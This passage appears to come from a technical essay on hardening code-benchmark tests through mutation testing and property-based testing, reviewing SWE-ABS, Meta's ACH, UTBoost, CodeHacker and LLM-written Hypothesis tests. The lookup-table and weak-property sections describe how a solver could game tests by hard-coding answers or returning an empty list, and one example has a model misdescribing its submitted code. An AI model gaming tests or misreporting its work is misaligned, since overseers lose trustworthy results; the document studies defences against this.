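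Hamidi and colleagues also tried to repair the expected answers. They gave a model the task description and the inputs that triggered a fault, hid the faulty program, and asked for new expected answers. For suites chosen by mutation score, detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average. The largest gain was from 1% to 28.6%, on GPT-5-mini's faults in BigCodeBench. Their table shows no change for suites chosen by coverage. New expected answers should help however the tester chose the inputs, so this result is hard to explain and leaves the size of the gain uncertain.

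### What the runs cost

The basic running time of mutation testing is the number of mutants multiplied by the time the suite takes to run. With 1,000 mutants and a five-minute suite, that is 5,000 minutes, or about 83 machine-hours. Papadakis and colleagues left out 126 of their 357 Java bugs because the analysis would have taken more than an hour per test suite, and they needed 21 suites for each bug.

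Several shortcuts reduce machine time without changing the result. A tool can stop at the first failing test, so killed mutants take less time than survivors. It can also skip tests that never execute the changed line. If no test executes that line, the tool can count the mutant as surviving without running any tests. If the suite above kills 800 of the 1,000 mutants, on average halfway through a run, stopping at the first failure cuts the total from 83 machine-hours to 50. The work is also easy to divide among many machines.

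Human time is harder to save, because somebody has to read the surviving mutants. If a test suite scores 80% on 1,000 mutants, 200 survive, and many of those may be equivalent to the original program. Companies that use mutation testing at scale therefore generate far fewer mutants.

Google mutates only the code in a proposed change and shows developers a few of the mutants during code review. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) analysed almost 15 million mutants and found that developers who worked with them wrote more tests, and that fewer mutants survived over time. It also analysed past fixes and linked mutants to real high-priority bugs. Developers who choose to use such a tool may already care more about testing, which could explain part of the difference.

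Meta's system, ACH, starts from a type of bug that worries the company. Foster and colleagues describe a trial on privacy bugs that used Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, for every step that needed a language model. The model received a past privacy bug and a class, and wrote a version of the class with a similar bug. ACH kept this mutant only if it compiled and survived all the existing tests. If the model then judged that the mutant was not equivalent to the original, it wrote a test that had to pass on the original and fail on the mutant.

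ACH stopped at one surviving mutant per class, so 10,795 classes gave only 9,095 mutants. The model classified 4,660 of these as real faults, and ACH produced 571 tests from them. 277 of those tests covered no new lines, so a system that kept only tests that raised line coverage would have discarded them.

The model made more equivalent mutants than fixed rules do, and a quarter of its mutants were trivially the same as the original. On its own, the model was mediocre at detecting equivalent mutants. It caught 47% of them, and 79% of those it flagged were equivalent. After simple preprocessing, these figures rose to 96% and 95%. Mistakes matter less in this design than in ordinary mutation testing, because engineers review the finished tests rather than a list of surviving mutants. If the model misses an equivalent mutant, no test can kill it, and the system wastes only some computing time.

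Engineers who reviewed the tests for WhatsApp and Messenger accepted 73% of them but judged only 36% relevant to privacy. Many of the others covered unusual cases or code that had no tests, so the engineers kept them.

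## How many wrong solutions do mutation-strengthened tests reject?

Researchers have used surviving mutants to strengthen whole test suites. They write a wrong solution that passes the current tests, write a test that it fails, and keep the test only if the reference solution passes it.

This kind of work on language models started with EvalPlus, from *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023). EvalPlus had a model write extra test inputs for the 164 HumanEval problems, then automatically altered those inputs to make more. The new suite had about 80 times as many tests and exposed many wrong programs that the old one had accepted. EvalPlus mutates inputs rather than programs, and it generates a large variety of them without checking which wrong program each one would catch.

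### How SWE-ABS writes its tests

SWE-ABS, by Yu and colleagues, strengthens the tests of SWE-bench in two stages, with GPT-5 doing the writing in both.

The first stage looks for code near the fix that no test runs. The model receives the issue, the reference patch and the project's tests, and writes more tests. It then checks them for details that only the reference has. In one task from Astropy, an astronomy library, a draft test required an error message to match the reference's word for word. The revised test looks only for the column names and a few words such as "expected" and "found". A correct patch whose message lacks those words would still fail, but the old message already contained them, so most fixes would probably keep them.

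A program then traces which lines supply values to the changed lines and which lines use the changed lines' results, a technique called *program slicing*. If the tests miss any of these lines, the model writes tests that run them. The slice covers only the function or class that the patch changed, so it can miss effects elsewhere in the project.

In the Django password task, the project's test runs the line that passes the password on, so coverage doesn't reveal the gap in the test. The gap becomes visible only when someone writes a patch that leaves out the conversion to text and the patch passes.

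In the second stage, the model deliberately writes such patches, producing up to two mutants per task. Each mutant must pass the existing tests, relate to the issue and behave wrongly. These mutants are subtler than swapping `<` for `<=`. Another Astropy task concerns a file format that marks missing values with the word "NO" in any mix of upper and lower case. The mutant accepted "NO" and "no" but rejected "No", which the existing tests had not tried.

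Models then cast three votes on each mutant, judging whether it relates to the issue and whether it behaves the same as the reference. Their verdicts agreed with a person's on 98 of 100 sampled mutants. The vote is necessary because the model that writes the mutants can misdescribe them. For a task from the plotting library Matplotlib, it explained how its mutant mishandled grid lines, but the code it submitted was the reference patch with a comment removed.

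SWE-ABS uses the mutants in two ways:

- If a wrong mutant passes, the model writes a test that the mutant fails and the reference passes. In the Django task, the strengthened suite supplies the number 123456 as the password and expects the text `'123456'`.
- If a mutant that behaves like the reference fails, the test is too strict, and the model loosens it until both pass.

Equivalent mutants, which only waste a tester's time in ordinary mutation testing, therefore help find false rejects. In the distinct-numbers task, a mutant might return the right numbers as a tuple instead of a list. If the voters accept it as equivalent, the model has to rewrite the tests to compare only the numbers and their order.

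### What the new tests rejected

Yu and colleagues took the 30 best agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025 and collected the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). The paper counts a task as strengthened if at least one patch that had passed now fails, and 251 of the 500 tasks met that definition. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth. Agents lost 14.6 percentage points on average.

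Dividing each agent's loss by its original score gives the share of its passing patches that the new tests rejected. That share ranges from 14% to 26% among the 30 agents. It depends on more than the model, since two agents that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 14% and 23% of their passing patches. In a separate comparison of models that had only a command line, GPT-5.2 lost 21% and the much weaker GPT-5 nano lost 34%. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which passing solutions are more often wrong when the solver finds the tasks hard.

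Many of the rejected patches were plainly wrong. One Django task concerned a "Save as new" button, which creates a new record and so should appear to users with permission to add records. The old code checked for permission to change records instead. One agent's patch required both permissions, so the button stayed hidden from users who could only add. None of the original tests covered such a user. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, Yu and colleagues attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes.

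Most of the gain came before the mutants. Yu and colleagues measured the effect of adding each step:

| Tests | Tasks strengthened | Average loss per agent (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's initial tests | 190 | 10.3 |
| With tests for uncovered lines | 198 | 11.3 |
| With tests against mutants | 251 | 14.6 |

The coverage step added 8 tasks, while the mutants added 53. (One sentence in the paper gives 44, but its table and the conference slides by Yu and colleagues both give 53.) With 30 agents and 500 tasks, one percentage point is 150 patches, so the tests against mutants rejected roughly 490 patches that the earlier tests had passed. That is about 4% of all passing patches and a little over a fifth of the 2,184. Most of the rejections came from asking a strong model for more tests while showing it the reference patch.

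The method also strengthened the tests for 97 of 150 sampled SWE-bench Pro tasks (65%). This doesn't show that Pro's tests are worse than Verified's, because the researchers sampled only Pro tasks that at least one agent had passed. The Verified figure includes tasks that no agent has passed, which can't count as strengthened.

### When the new tests are wrong

After both rounds of loosening, Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand. On 53 tasks (unrelated to the 53 that the mutants added), the tests still required something that only the reference patch did.

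One of these tasks came from pytest, a Python testing tool, which crashed when displaying raw bytes. The original developer fixed the crash and also shortened the displayed value to 42 characters. The new tests required the output to be at most 42 characters, a limit that wasn't in the issue, so they rejected a patch that fixed the crash and used pytest's usual limit of 240.

Valid fixes often differ from the developer's. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* reviews a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed from the developer's code, and some changed a different part of the program than the developer did.

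The researchers corrected the tests on the 53 tasks by hand, and the headline results include those corrections. They also report the results with the 53 tasks left out:

| Version of the tests | Tasks strengthened | Passing patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-ABS without the 53 tasks | 206 | 1,683 (15.2%) |
| SWE-ABS with the 53 corrected by hand | 251 | 2,184 (19.8%) |

The corrected tests on those 53 tasks therefore account for 501 rejections, or 23% of the total. The paper reports a false-negative rate of 10.6% (53 of 500), but this is the share of tasks whose new tests were too strict. The share of valid patches rejected could be much lower or higher, depending on how many agents wrote valid fixes that the strict tests reject.

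To get from the rejected patches to the wrong ones, we have to make two corrections:

wrong patches = rejected patches − valid patches rejected + wrong patches still passing.

If every new test is right, all 2,184 rejected patches are wrong, and so are at least 19.78% of the patches that passed the original tests. If some of the new tests are still too strict, the true share could be lower. The researchers inspected the tests for each task by hand, which makes this less likely, but they analysed only 100 of the rejected patches, so it remains possible.

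Even the password example is debatable, because a reader could reasonably assume that passwords are always text and leave out the conversion. The 25 patches that left it out are wrong only if Django has to accept a number as a password.

Wang, Pradel and Liu estimated the share of wrong patches at about 11% for SWE-bench Verified. If that were the true share here and the tests had rejected every wrong patch, 44% of the rejections would be mistakes, which seems high after a hand inspection. However, the two studies used patches from different agents, so both estimates could be right.

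### Wrong solutions that still pass

The last term in the formula, the number of wrong patches that the new tests miss, is unknown. Yu and colleagues had a second model, GLM-4.7, try to strengthen the tests for 50 of the tasks. It succeeded on 31, as many as GPT-5 did, but its tests lowered the agents' scores by 15.9 points on average, compared with 19.4 for GPT-5's. Unless all the extra patches that GPT-5's tests rejected were correct, GLM-4.7's tests missed some wrong patches, and there's no reason to think that GPT-5's tests caught them all.

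*Probe to Generate* (2026) found that 385 of the 500 tasks (77%) had at least one altered version of the reference patch that passed every existing test. One altered version changed how Django escapes special characters in web pages but left out the matching change in the code that turns addresses into links. It passed because the project's test checked only the escaping. The 77% counts tasks where a wrong patch could pass, whereas the 251 tasks in SWE-ABS are those where the stronger tests rejected a patch that an agent had written.

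Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, measured how much showing a model the existing tests helps it to write a mutant that evades them. Each of five models received a problem from HumanEval or MBPP with its correct solution and had one attempt at a subtly wrong version. The researchers counted a mutant as a verified fault if it passed the original tests and failed at least one of the EvalPlus tests. With the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the results were:

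| Mutants from | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, shown the tests | 88% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, not shown the tests | 12% | 23% |
| mutmut, a rule-based tool | 4% | 6% |

When the model couldn't see the tests, most of its mutants were too obvious and failed an existing test. Execution feedback narrowed the gap, and with up to two retries the model reached 98% on HumanEval when it saw the tests and 84% when it didn't. These mutants take more resources to generate than those of a rule-based tool, but a larger share of them are usable. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini needed 37 seconds per verified fault on HumanEval, compared with 54 for mutmut.

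In the single-attempt experiment, 65 of Gemini's mutants also passed the EvalPlus tests. One of the researchers read them all and judged 49 to be real bugs, 9 equivalent to the correct program and 7 impossible to settle from the task description. One of the 49 was for a problem that asks how often one string occurs in another, and neither suite tests an empty string. Gemini wrote one mutant for each of the 542 problems, so on 9% of them it produced a real bug that the heavily strengthened EvalPlus suite misses. It was given only the original tests, so it wasn't trying to evade the stronger suite. The exact figure is uncertain because only one person labeled the mutants, but even if half the labels were wrong, the stronger suite would still have many gaps.

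Yao and colleagues argue that test suites like SWE-ABS's miss wrong patches because they are written before any attempt is seen, so they catch only the failures their writer anticipated. When they ran SWE-ABS on three other benchmarks, it rejected 8.5% of the passing attempts, and none on SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of long engineering projects. Their method, TestJack, finds more faults but needs a new audit for every attempt, whereas a strengthened suite takes few resources to rerun.

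### The cost, and the comparison with UTBoost

SWE-ABS cost an average of $2.50 per task in model fees, or $1,250 for all 500 tasks, and took about 18.5 minutes per task. It strengthened 251 of the tasks, or $4.98 per strengthened task. UTBoost, an earlier tool, cost $1.60 per task, but by Yu and colleagues' count it strengthened only 10 tasks, or $80 per strengthened task.

In *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o chose where in a project's test files to add tests and then wrote them, without seeing the reference patch. The tool ran these tests on both the reference patch and an agent's patch, and two of the researchers reviewed every case where the results differed. One task required a plotting library to fit a curve to data with gaps. The original test removed the same points from both coordinates, but UTBoost's test removed a point from only one, which made an agent's patch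 crash.

The $80 figure depends on the count of 10 tasks. The UTBoost paper itself reports 26 tasks with insufficient tests in SWE-bench Verified, which would make the cost about $31 per task. The two papers tested different collections of patches, which may explain part of the difference. On those 26 tasks, the new tests rejected 92 of the 584 patches that had passed (15.7%). That percentage is weak evidence about the benchmark as a whole because it covers only tasks already known to have weak tests.

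SWE-ABS still found far more, but probably not mainly because of its mutants. Its initial tests alone strengthened 190 tasks. The model that wrote them had an advantage over UTBoost's because it was newer and could see the reference patch.

Neither cost includes people's time. If the hand inspection of SWE-ABS's tests took ten minutes per task, it would add 83 hours, which would cost more than the model fees at almost any wage. Without the inspection, the tests for 53 tasks would have stayed too strict.

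UTBoost also found a problem that new tests can't fix. SWE-bench's grader misread its text logs when a test's entry ran over two lines. Correcting this exposed 79 wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified that the grader had marked as passing, almost as many as the 92 that the new tests caught. It's worth checking that a grader reads existing test results correctly before adding more tests.

### Tests against one program at a time

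In some programming contests, competitors can "hack" each other's programs by submitting an input that breaks them. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had models do the same to contest programs that were known to be wrong but had passed the CodeContests+ tests.

The system first tests its input validator on invalid inputs and its answer checker on plausible wrong answers and unusual right ones, then repairs whatever fails. People had to step in for fewer than 5% of cases. Next, the model reads the wrong program, runs it on small inputs to check for suspected bugs, and writes code to generate an input that makes it fail. A verified contest solution supplies the expected output, so the model only has to find the input.

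Mutation-strengthened tests cut the fraction of wrong programs that pass from 14.3% to 3.7% on 1,000 problems graded by comparing output with the expected answer, and from 16.0% to 4.0% on 1,000 problems that need a custom answer checker. The fraction of correct programs that pass fell by less than 0.25 percentage points in both groups. If half of the candidates are correct, the share of passing programs that are wrong falls from about 13% to 4% in the first group.

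These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the researchers seem to have measured them on the same wrong programs that the models had attacked. When the researchers regraded new programs from language models on the strengthened benchmark, pass rates fell by only 1.7 to 3.5 percentage points. The new tests therefore rejected about 2% of the DeepSeek V3.2 solutions that had passed before, and 7% of those from Qwen3-32B, the weakest model they regraded. In the attacks themselves, even the best attacker, DeepSeek V3.2, broke only 65% of the programs it targeted, and 24% with its reasoning turned off.

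*MIST-RL* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to write better tests from the start. The training rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for each test that killed a mutant no earlier test had killed. A test that killed nothing new earned a penalty, which grew as the suite got longer. On HumanEval problems, the trained model's tests killed 74.0% of the mutants, compared with 45.5% for CodeRM-8B, the test-writing model it started from. It also used fewer tests, 6.1 per problem instead of 7.6.

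The researchers then used the tests to choose the best of ten candidate programs for each of 164 problems. The chosen program was correct on 80 problems (48.8%), compared with 75 (45.7%) using CodeRM-8B's tests. With twenty candidates per problem, the lead shrank to two problems. A perfect choice from ten candidates would have solved 70%, so a much higher mutation score closed only a small part of the gap between CodeRM-8B's result and a perfect choice.

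One likely reason is that many of the tests were wrong. Only 74.9% of the trained model's tests passed on the correct solution. Killing many mutants does not make a test useful if it also rejects the correct solution.

### The need for a reference solution

Most of these methods depend on a reference solution at several points. SWE-ABS shows the model the reference patch, derives the mutants from it and discards any new test that the patch fails. Kiele and colleagues show the correct solution to the model that writes the mutants, and CodeHacker gets every expected answer from a verified solution. All three therefore inherit any bug in the reference.

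Benchmarks always have a reference solution. A programmer who is translating a working program into another language or making it faster has one too, because the old program can supply the answers. A programmer who asks a model for something new usually has only the description. A model can still write wrong solutions and tests to catch them, but there is no trusted program to show which tests are wrong. Yu and colleagues list this dependence on a reference solution as a limitation of SWE-ABS and suggest property-based testing as one way to reduce it.

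## How does property-based testing check answers nobody wrote down?

In property-based testing, the tester writes a *property*, a general statement that must hold for every valid input, and a program checks it on many randomly generated inputs. This requires neither a reference solution nor a list of expected outputs.

Claessen and Hughes introduced property-based testing in 2000 with QuickCheck, a Haskell library. The best-known Python library for it is Hypothesis, released in early 2015, according to Increment's *In praise of property-based testing* (2019).

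### Writing the property

The distinct-numbers function has to return its numbers in ascending order. A tester can check that without knowing the right answer for any particular list:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_distinct(xs):
    ys = distinct(xs)
    assert all(a < b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))  # ascending
```

The expression `st.lists(st.integers())` is the *generator*. It produces lists of whole numbers, including the empty list and lists with negative or repeated numbers. By default, Hypothesis draws 100 lists and checks the function's output on each.

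This property is too weak on its own. A function that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list has no neighbouring numbers to compare. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, make the same point about a sorting program that loses elements, since whatever remains is still in order. One more line closes the gap:

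```python
    assert set(ys) == set(xs)                      # same numbers
```

The empty-list function now fails on the first non-empty list. Together, the two lines allow only one answer for each input, because a set of numbers has only one ascending order. They don't check the result's type, so they also accept the program that returns a tuple, which the three visible tests rejected.

A test writer can easily leave a gap without noticing. The Hypothesis documentation tests a sorting function with almost the same two checks, that the output is in ascending order and that it has the same set of elements as the input. A sort must keep repeated elements, but comparing sets ignores repeats. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a faulty quicksort that drops every element equal to the one it is comparing against. This quicksort would pass the documentation's test, and it would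 also be a correct answer to the distinct-numbers task. The paper's own test exposes the fault by counting how often each element occurs.

The documentation's test can also reject a correct sort. Its generator includes floating-point numbers, which can take the value "not a number" (NaN), and every "less than or equal" comparison with NaN is false. Any list that contains NaN and another number therefore fails the ascending check, however the function sorts it.

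### Shrinking a failing input

The first random input that fails is often long and hard to read, so Hypothesis *shrinks* it. It tries simpler versions of the input and keeps each one that still fails. Suppose the program is `list(set(xs))` and the first failing list is `[5120, 77, -36]`, for which it returns `[5120, -36, 77]`. The search might go like this:

1. Remove 5120. The program returns `[-36, 77]`, which is correct, so 5120 stays.
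2. Remove 77. The program returns `[5120, -36]`, which is still wrong, so the shorter list replaces the original.
3. Replace 5120 with 0. The program returns `[0, -36]`, still wrong.
4. Move −36 towards zero. The program still fails at `[0, -1]`, but passes at `[0, 0]`.

Hypothesis then reports `[0, -1]`. The list is short enough for a programmer to see that the program never sorts. Short failing inputs also help language models repair programs. *PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave three models one failing input for each faulty program and asked for a repair. On the easy LiveCodeBench problems, the shortest failing input raised the pass rate by 13.2 percentage points and the longest by 9.1. On the hard ones, the gains were 4.0 and 2.2 points.

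### Four kinds of property

Most specifications don't reduce to two lines of code, so testers look for partial statements that are easy to check. There are four common kinds:

- An *invariant* is a condition on a single output. For example, NumPy, a numerical library for Python, draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, and these can never be negative. Checking that exposed a rounding fault that sometimes made them negative.
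- A *round trip* applies an operation and then its inverse, which should restore the starting point. In one library for Amazon's cloud services, a function split a dictionary into chunks. Joining the chunks didn't restore the dictionary, because the function kept returning the first chunk.
- A *simple model* is a slow or crude program that is easier to get right. A tester can compare a fast function for the largest number in a list with the last element of the sorted list.
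- A *metamorphic relation* connects the outputs of two runs. For example, sin(π − *x*) must equal sin(*x*), even if the tester knows neither value.

Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) report the bugs in NumPy and the cloud library in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*. They had a coding agent look for such statements in Python packages.

A metamorphic relation for the distinct-numbers task is that reversing the input must not change the output. Checking this requires very little knowledge of the task but catches very few errors. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies the relation. So does `list(set(xs))` for most lists, because its output order depends mainly on the numbers' slots in the hash table. `list(set(xs))` breaks the relation only when two numbers map to the same slot, as in `[0, 8]` and `[8, 0]`, which it returns unchanged.

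Relations can also be false, which leads to false alarms. In *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026), a model-written test for a parser of YAML, a format for configuration files, was based on the relation that adding spaces at the end of a file changes nothing. In one kind of YAML text block, those spaces can become part of the content, so the test raised a false alarm. *LLMORPH* (2026) applied metamorphic relations to the answers of language models. The researchers read 937 violations by hand and found that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

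Naziri and colleagues classified a sample of 500 tests that an agent built on Claude Opus 5 wrote for ten large programs. About 54% checked a condition on one run, including comparisons with an answer that the test computed itself. Another 21% related two runs, 19% compared the program with another implementation, and 3.5% checked round trips. For 78% of the tests, the program's documentation stated the property being tested. A written specification can therefore supply properties even when nobody has worked out any expected outputs.

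### How many inputs are enough?

Suppose a fault shows up on a fraction *t* of the inputs that the generator draws. One random input misses it with probability 1 − *t*, and *N* independent inputs all miss it with probability

(1 − *t*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

| Fraction of inputs that expose the fault | Missed after 20 inputs | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 0.003% | practically never |
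| 1% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

With its default of 100 inputs, Hypothesis therefore has a more than one-in-three chance of missing a fault that affects 1% of inputs. The formula assumes independent draws, but Hypothesis deliberately tries edge cases such as zero and the empty list, so it finds faults there more often than the formula predicts.

The same formula shows what a clean run proves. If all *N* inputs pass, we can ask how large *t* could be before such a run becomes implausible, say less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *t*)<sup>*N*</sup> = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *N* ln(1 − *t*) ≈ −3. For small *t*, ln(1 − *t*) is close to −*t*, so

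*t* ≈ 3/*N*.

If a program passes on *n* random inputs, it probably fails on less than 3/*n* of all inputs, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. The limit is 3% after 100 passes and 0.3% after 1,000. A program that fails on 3% of inputs still passes a 100-input run about 5% of the time, but this doesn't mean that a program that passes is 95% likely to be correct. Retries add to the risk, as they do with hidden tests. If a loop tries 20 such programs, the chance that at least one passes is about 62%, but with 1,000 inputs per run it is negligible. A loop therefore needs more inputs per run than a person who checks one program once.

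The bound applies only to the distribution of inputs that the generator draws from. If the generator picks numbers from 0 to 7, `list(set(xs))` never fails. A million passes would put *t* below 3 in a million, which is correct for those lists, where *t* is zero, but doesn't apply to `[1000, 1]`. If the generator instead draws two numbers at random from 0 to a million, the program returns them in the wrong order about half the time, so the chance that ten such lists all pass is about 1 in 1,000.

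A tester can check whether a generator is too narrow by running the property on a program known to be wrong, such as `list(set(xs))`. If the program passes, the generator is too narrow. *Etna* (2026), a platform for comparing generators, uses the same idea. Its designers plant faults and count how many each generator exposes.

### Why a lookup table fails

Random inputs are a strong defence against memorised answers. They don't exist until the test runs, so nobody can fit a program to them in advance (*Hypothesis-awkward*, 2026).

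Random inputs protect against hard-coded answers only if there are many possible inputs. There are 73 lists of at most two whole numbers from 0 to 7, so a program that looked up its answers in a 73-entry table would pass every run. A fixed random seed creates the same weakness because every run repeats the same inputs.

Fresh inputs also make feedback much safer than it is with hidden tests, where every result reveals something about the tests. The tester can show the solver the exact list that failed, because the next run draws different lists and hard-coding an answer for that one would barely help.

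But a solver can exploit a weak property. If it can see that the test checks only for ascending order, it can pass most easily by always returning an empty list, which no number of random inputs will expose. It could also write a program that works only on inputs within the generator's range. Hiding the property and the generator would make both tricks harder, though neither is a problem if the property is complete and the range is wide.

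### How many faults do property tests find?

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, Ravi and Coblenz (2025) studied 426 Python programs that use Hypothesis and ran mutation testing on the test suites of 40 projects. The average property-based test found about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test. Tests that checked for exceptions, membership in a collection or the type of a result found the most mutants.

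The factor of 50 compares single tests, so it doesn't show that a whole suite of property tests would be 50 times better. Projects may have many more unit tests, and one property test runs on many inputs. Of the mutants that property tests found, they caught 76% within the first 20 inputs. The formula predicts this for faults that affect a sizeable fraction of inputs, but the 76% leaves out mutants that the tests never found.

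Jing and colleagues planted subtler faults, putting 365 bugs into 40 Python libraries and choosing only bugs that each library's own tests missed. An agent had to read the documentation and write Hypothesis tests. A bug counted as found if a test failed with the bug present and passed without it. Eight models released between November 2025 and April 2026, along with the newer Claude Opus 4.8, found between 42% and 83% of the bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the most, and Opus 4.8 found 81%.

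These rates don't carry over directly to ordinary bugs. The researchers picked faults that some property could expose, which raises the rates, but they also dropped most problems that two of the models had solved completely, which lowers them.

When an open-ended prompt didn't mention property-based testing, the agents wrote ordinary tests with fixed examples. Opus 4.8 found only 39% of the bugs this way, mostly because it stopped after finding one per problem. Sonnet 4.6 found 77%, and two models did better with examples than with properties. So part of the gain came from the instruction to cover the whole documentation. The two kinds of test also found different bugs. Sonnet 4.6's property tests reliably found 87% of the bugs, and adding its example tests raised this to 95%.

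The researchers read 20 failures from each combination of model and prompt. A wrong expected answer caused 59% of the example-test failures, while the generator caused most of the property-test failures. In 31% of them, the agent had told Hypothesis to discard the inputs that trigger the bug, and in another 31% the range of values was too narrow. Property-based testing therefore removes much of the work of finding right answers, but makes the choice of inputs more important.

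*Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in a smaller experiment. Of the 164 reference solutions in HumanEval, 21 failed the stronger EvalPlus tests. The researchers chose 16 with clear edge-case faults and had Claude Sonnet 4 write property tests and example tests for them. Each kind exposed 11 of the 16 faults, and together they exposed 13. The sample is too small to rank the methods.

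The property-based tests missed some faults because their generators left out the inputs that trigger them. One function was wrong for zero and negative numbers, but its generator started at 1. Another mishandled a string of exactly two spaces, which the text generator never produced. A slow Fibonacci function ran out of time on a generated input but not on the examples, because the generator went up to 100 and the examples stopped at 35.

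The researchers first removed 7 of 146 property tests (5%) and 48 of 468 example tests (10%) because the tests were wrong. This fits the idea that it is easier for a model to write a true general statement than a correct expected answer. In a retry loop, though, nobody would remove the wrong tests.

### Hunting for bugs in released software

The largest tests of property-based testing are searches for unknown bugs in real programs. Maaz and colleagues ran an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 over 933 modules from 100 Python packages. For each module, the agent read the code and its documentation, proposed properties, wrote and ran Hypothesis tests, and judged whether each failure was a real bug. It produced 984 bug reports.

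Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of the reports. They judged 56% to be valid bugs, and 32% both valid and worth reporting to the maintainers. They took the sample from the 80% of reports that a model had scored highest, so the rate for all 984 is probably lower. Under a stricter scoring scheme, 18 of the 21 best-scoring reports were valid.

The whole run cost $5,474, or $5.56 per report. The paper's figure of $9.93 per valid bug assumes that 56% of all the reports are valid. The same calculation gives about $17 per bug worth reporting.

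Some false alarms came from properties that sounded obviously true. The agent expected a function that computes the date of Easter to return a Sunday, and in some years it didn't. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can use the older Julian calendar, whose dates can fall on different weekdays in the modern calendar.

Naziri and colleagues applied the same agent design, previously used on Python libraries, to ten programs, including the PostgreSQL database, the GCC compiler and the job scheduler cronie. For cronie, the agent wrote a 92-line Python model of the manual's rules and compared the model's output with cronie's. A job set to run every second day from Sunday should run on Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday, but cronie also listed it for Monday at midnight.

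The researchers filed 180 bug reports:

| Outcome of the 180 reports | Number |
|---|---|
| Confirmed as new bugs | 65, of which 23 fixed |
| Confirmed, but someone else had already reported the bug | 44 |
| Awaiting a reply | 68 |
| Rejected | 3 |

Only 24 of the 180 were crashes, hangs or uncaught exceptions. The other 156 were wrong results, which a test can detect only by checking the output against something known about the right answer. These silent errors are the most likely to get through a loop that only runs the program.

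The rejection rate is low because a model discarded the failures it considered false alarms, and a person read every remaining candidate before filing it. When two of the researchers classified 30 randomly chosen failures from an earlier stage, only 9 (30%) were real. A comparable tool that never runs its own tests did worse, with 4 real failures out of 30.

Mature programs have few bugs left, so most of their test failures are bound to be false alarms. A larger share would be real in a retry loop, where many candidates are wrong. Measuring that share requires experiments on generated code.

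### Do properties reduce the number of wrong passes?

None of these studies runs property tests on solutions that passed a retry loop's visible tests and counts the wrong ones before and after, though two come close.

He and colleagues used properties to help a model revise its programs. The model writes a program, and either the same model or another writes five candidate properties and 64 test inputs per round. The system discards any property that contradicts the visible tests and inserts the others into the program as assertions, which stop it when they fail. The first model then sees the shortest failing input and revises its program, for up to five rounds.

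With a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, 64.4% of first attempts were correct and 25.3% ran normally but gave wrong answers. Inserting the properties cut these silent wrong answers to 12.6% and left the share of correct programs unchanged. Among programs that finished without an error, the share of wrong ones fell from 28% to 16%. After the model revised its programs, 74.5% were correct.

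The 64.4% did not change, which suggests that the properties rejected no correct programs. But the 25.3% may include programs that an ordinary loop would already reject for failing a visible test, so the effect on solutions that pass the visible tests could be smaller or larger.

In a separate test on 100 problems, the model could solve only 63, but it wrote a property that distinguished correct programs from wrong ones on 87. Discarding properties that contradicted the visible tests raised that number to 93. On the hard problems, the model solved 32% and wrote a usable property for 88% after filtering.

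*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error on larger projects. It split the specifications of 30 features into 291 single requirements. For each requirement, a model wrote an implementation that violated it but still passed the project's tests. The benchmark also included valid implementations that differed from the reference. Agents then wrote general checks and a set of inputs to run them on. This is slightly broader than property-based testing, because the agents could choose the inputs instead of drawing them at random.

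To show what these error rates could mean in a loop, the last column below applies them to the easier task from the worked example, where 24% of the solutions that pass the visible tests are wrong:

| Agent | Wrong implementations rejected | Tasks with a false alarm | Cost per task | Wrong share, starting from 24% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 82% | 23% | $0.74 | 7% |
| OpenCode with GLM-5.3 | 74% | 15% | $1.48 | 9% |
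| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 65% | 21% | $1.79 | 12% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67% | 27% | $0.43 | 13% |

The checks would cut the share of wrong solutions by roughly half to two-thirds, but almost half of the solutions rejected by GPT-5.6 Sol's checks would be correct. That is probably too pessimistic, because the benchmark counts a false alarm if the checks reject the reference or even one valid alternative, so a typical correct program would fail less often. The wrong implementations were also unusually subtle, since each had already passed the project's tests.

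Most of the false alarms came from checks that required a detail of the reference that isn't in the specification. The agents did much worse when the researchers showed them the wrong implementation as the reference. On a subset of 100 tasks, Claude Opus 5's checks caught 33% of the wrong implementations, down from 66%. GPT-5.6 Sol's checks still caught most of them, but they rejected the correct implementation on 29% of the tasks, up from 4%.

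This matters in a retry loop, where the only program available may be wrong. It seems safer to write the properties from the specification before any candidate exists, and not to show the candidates to the model that writes the properties.

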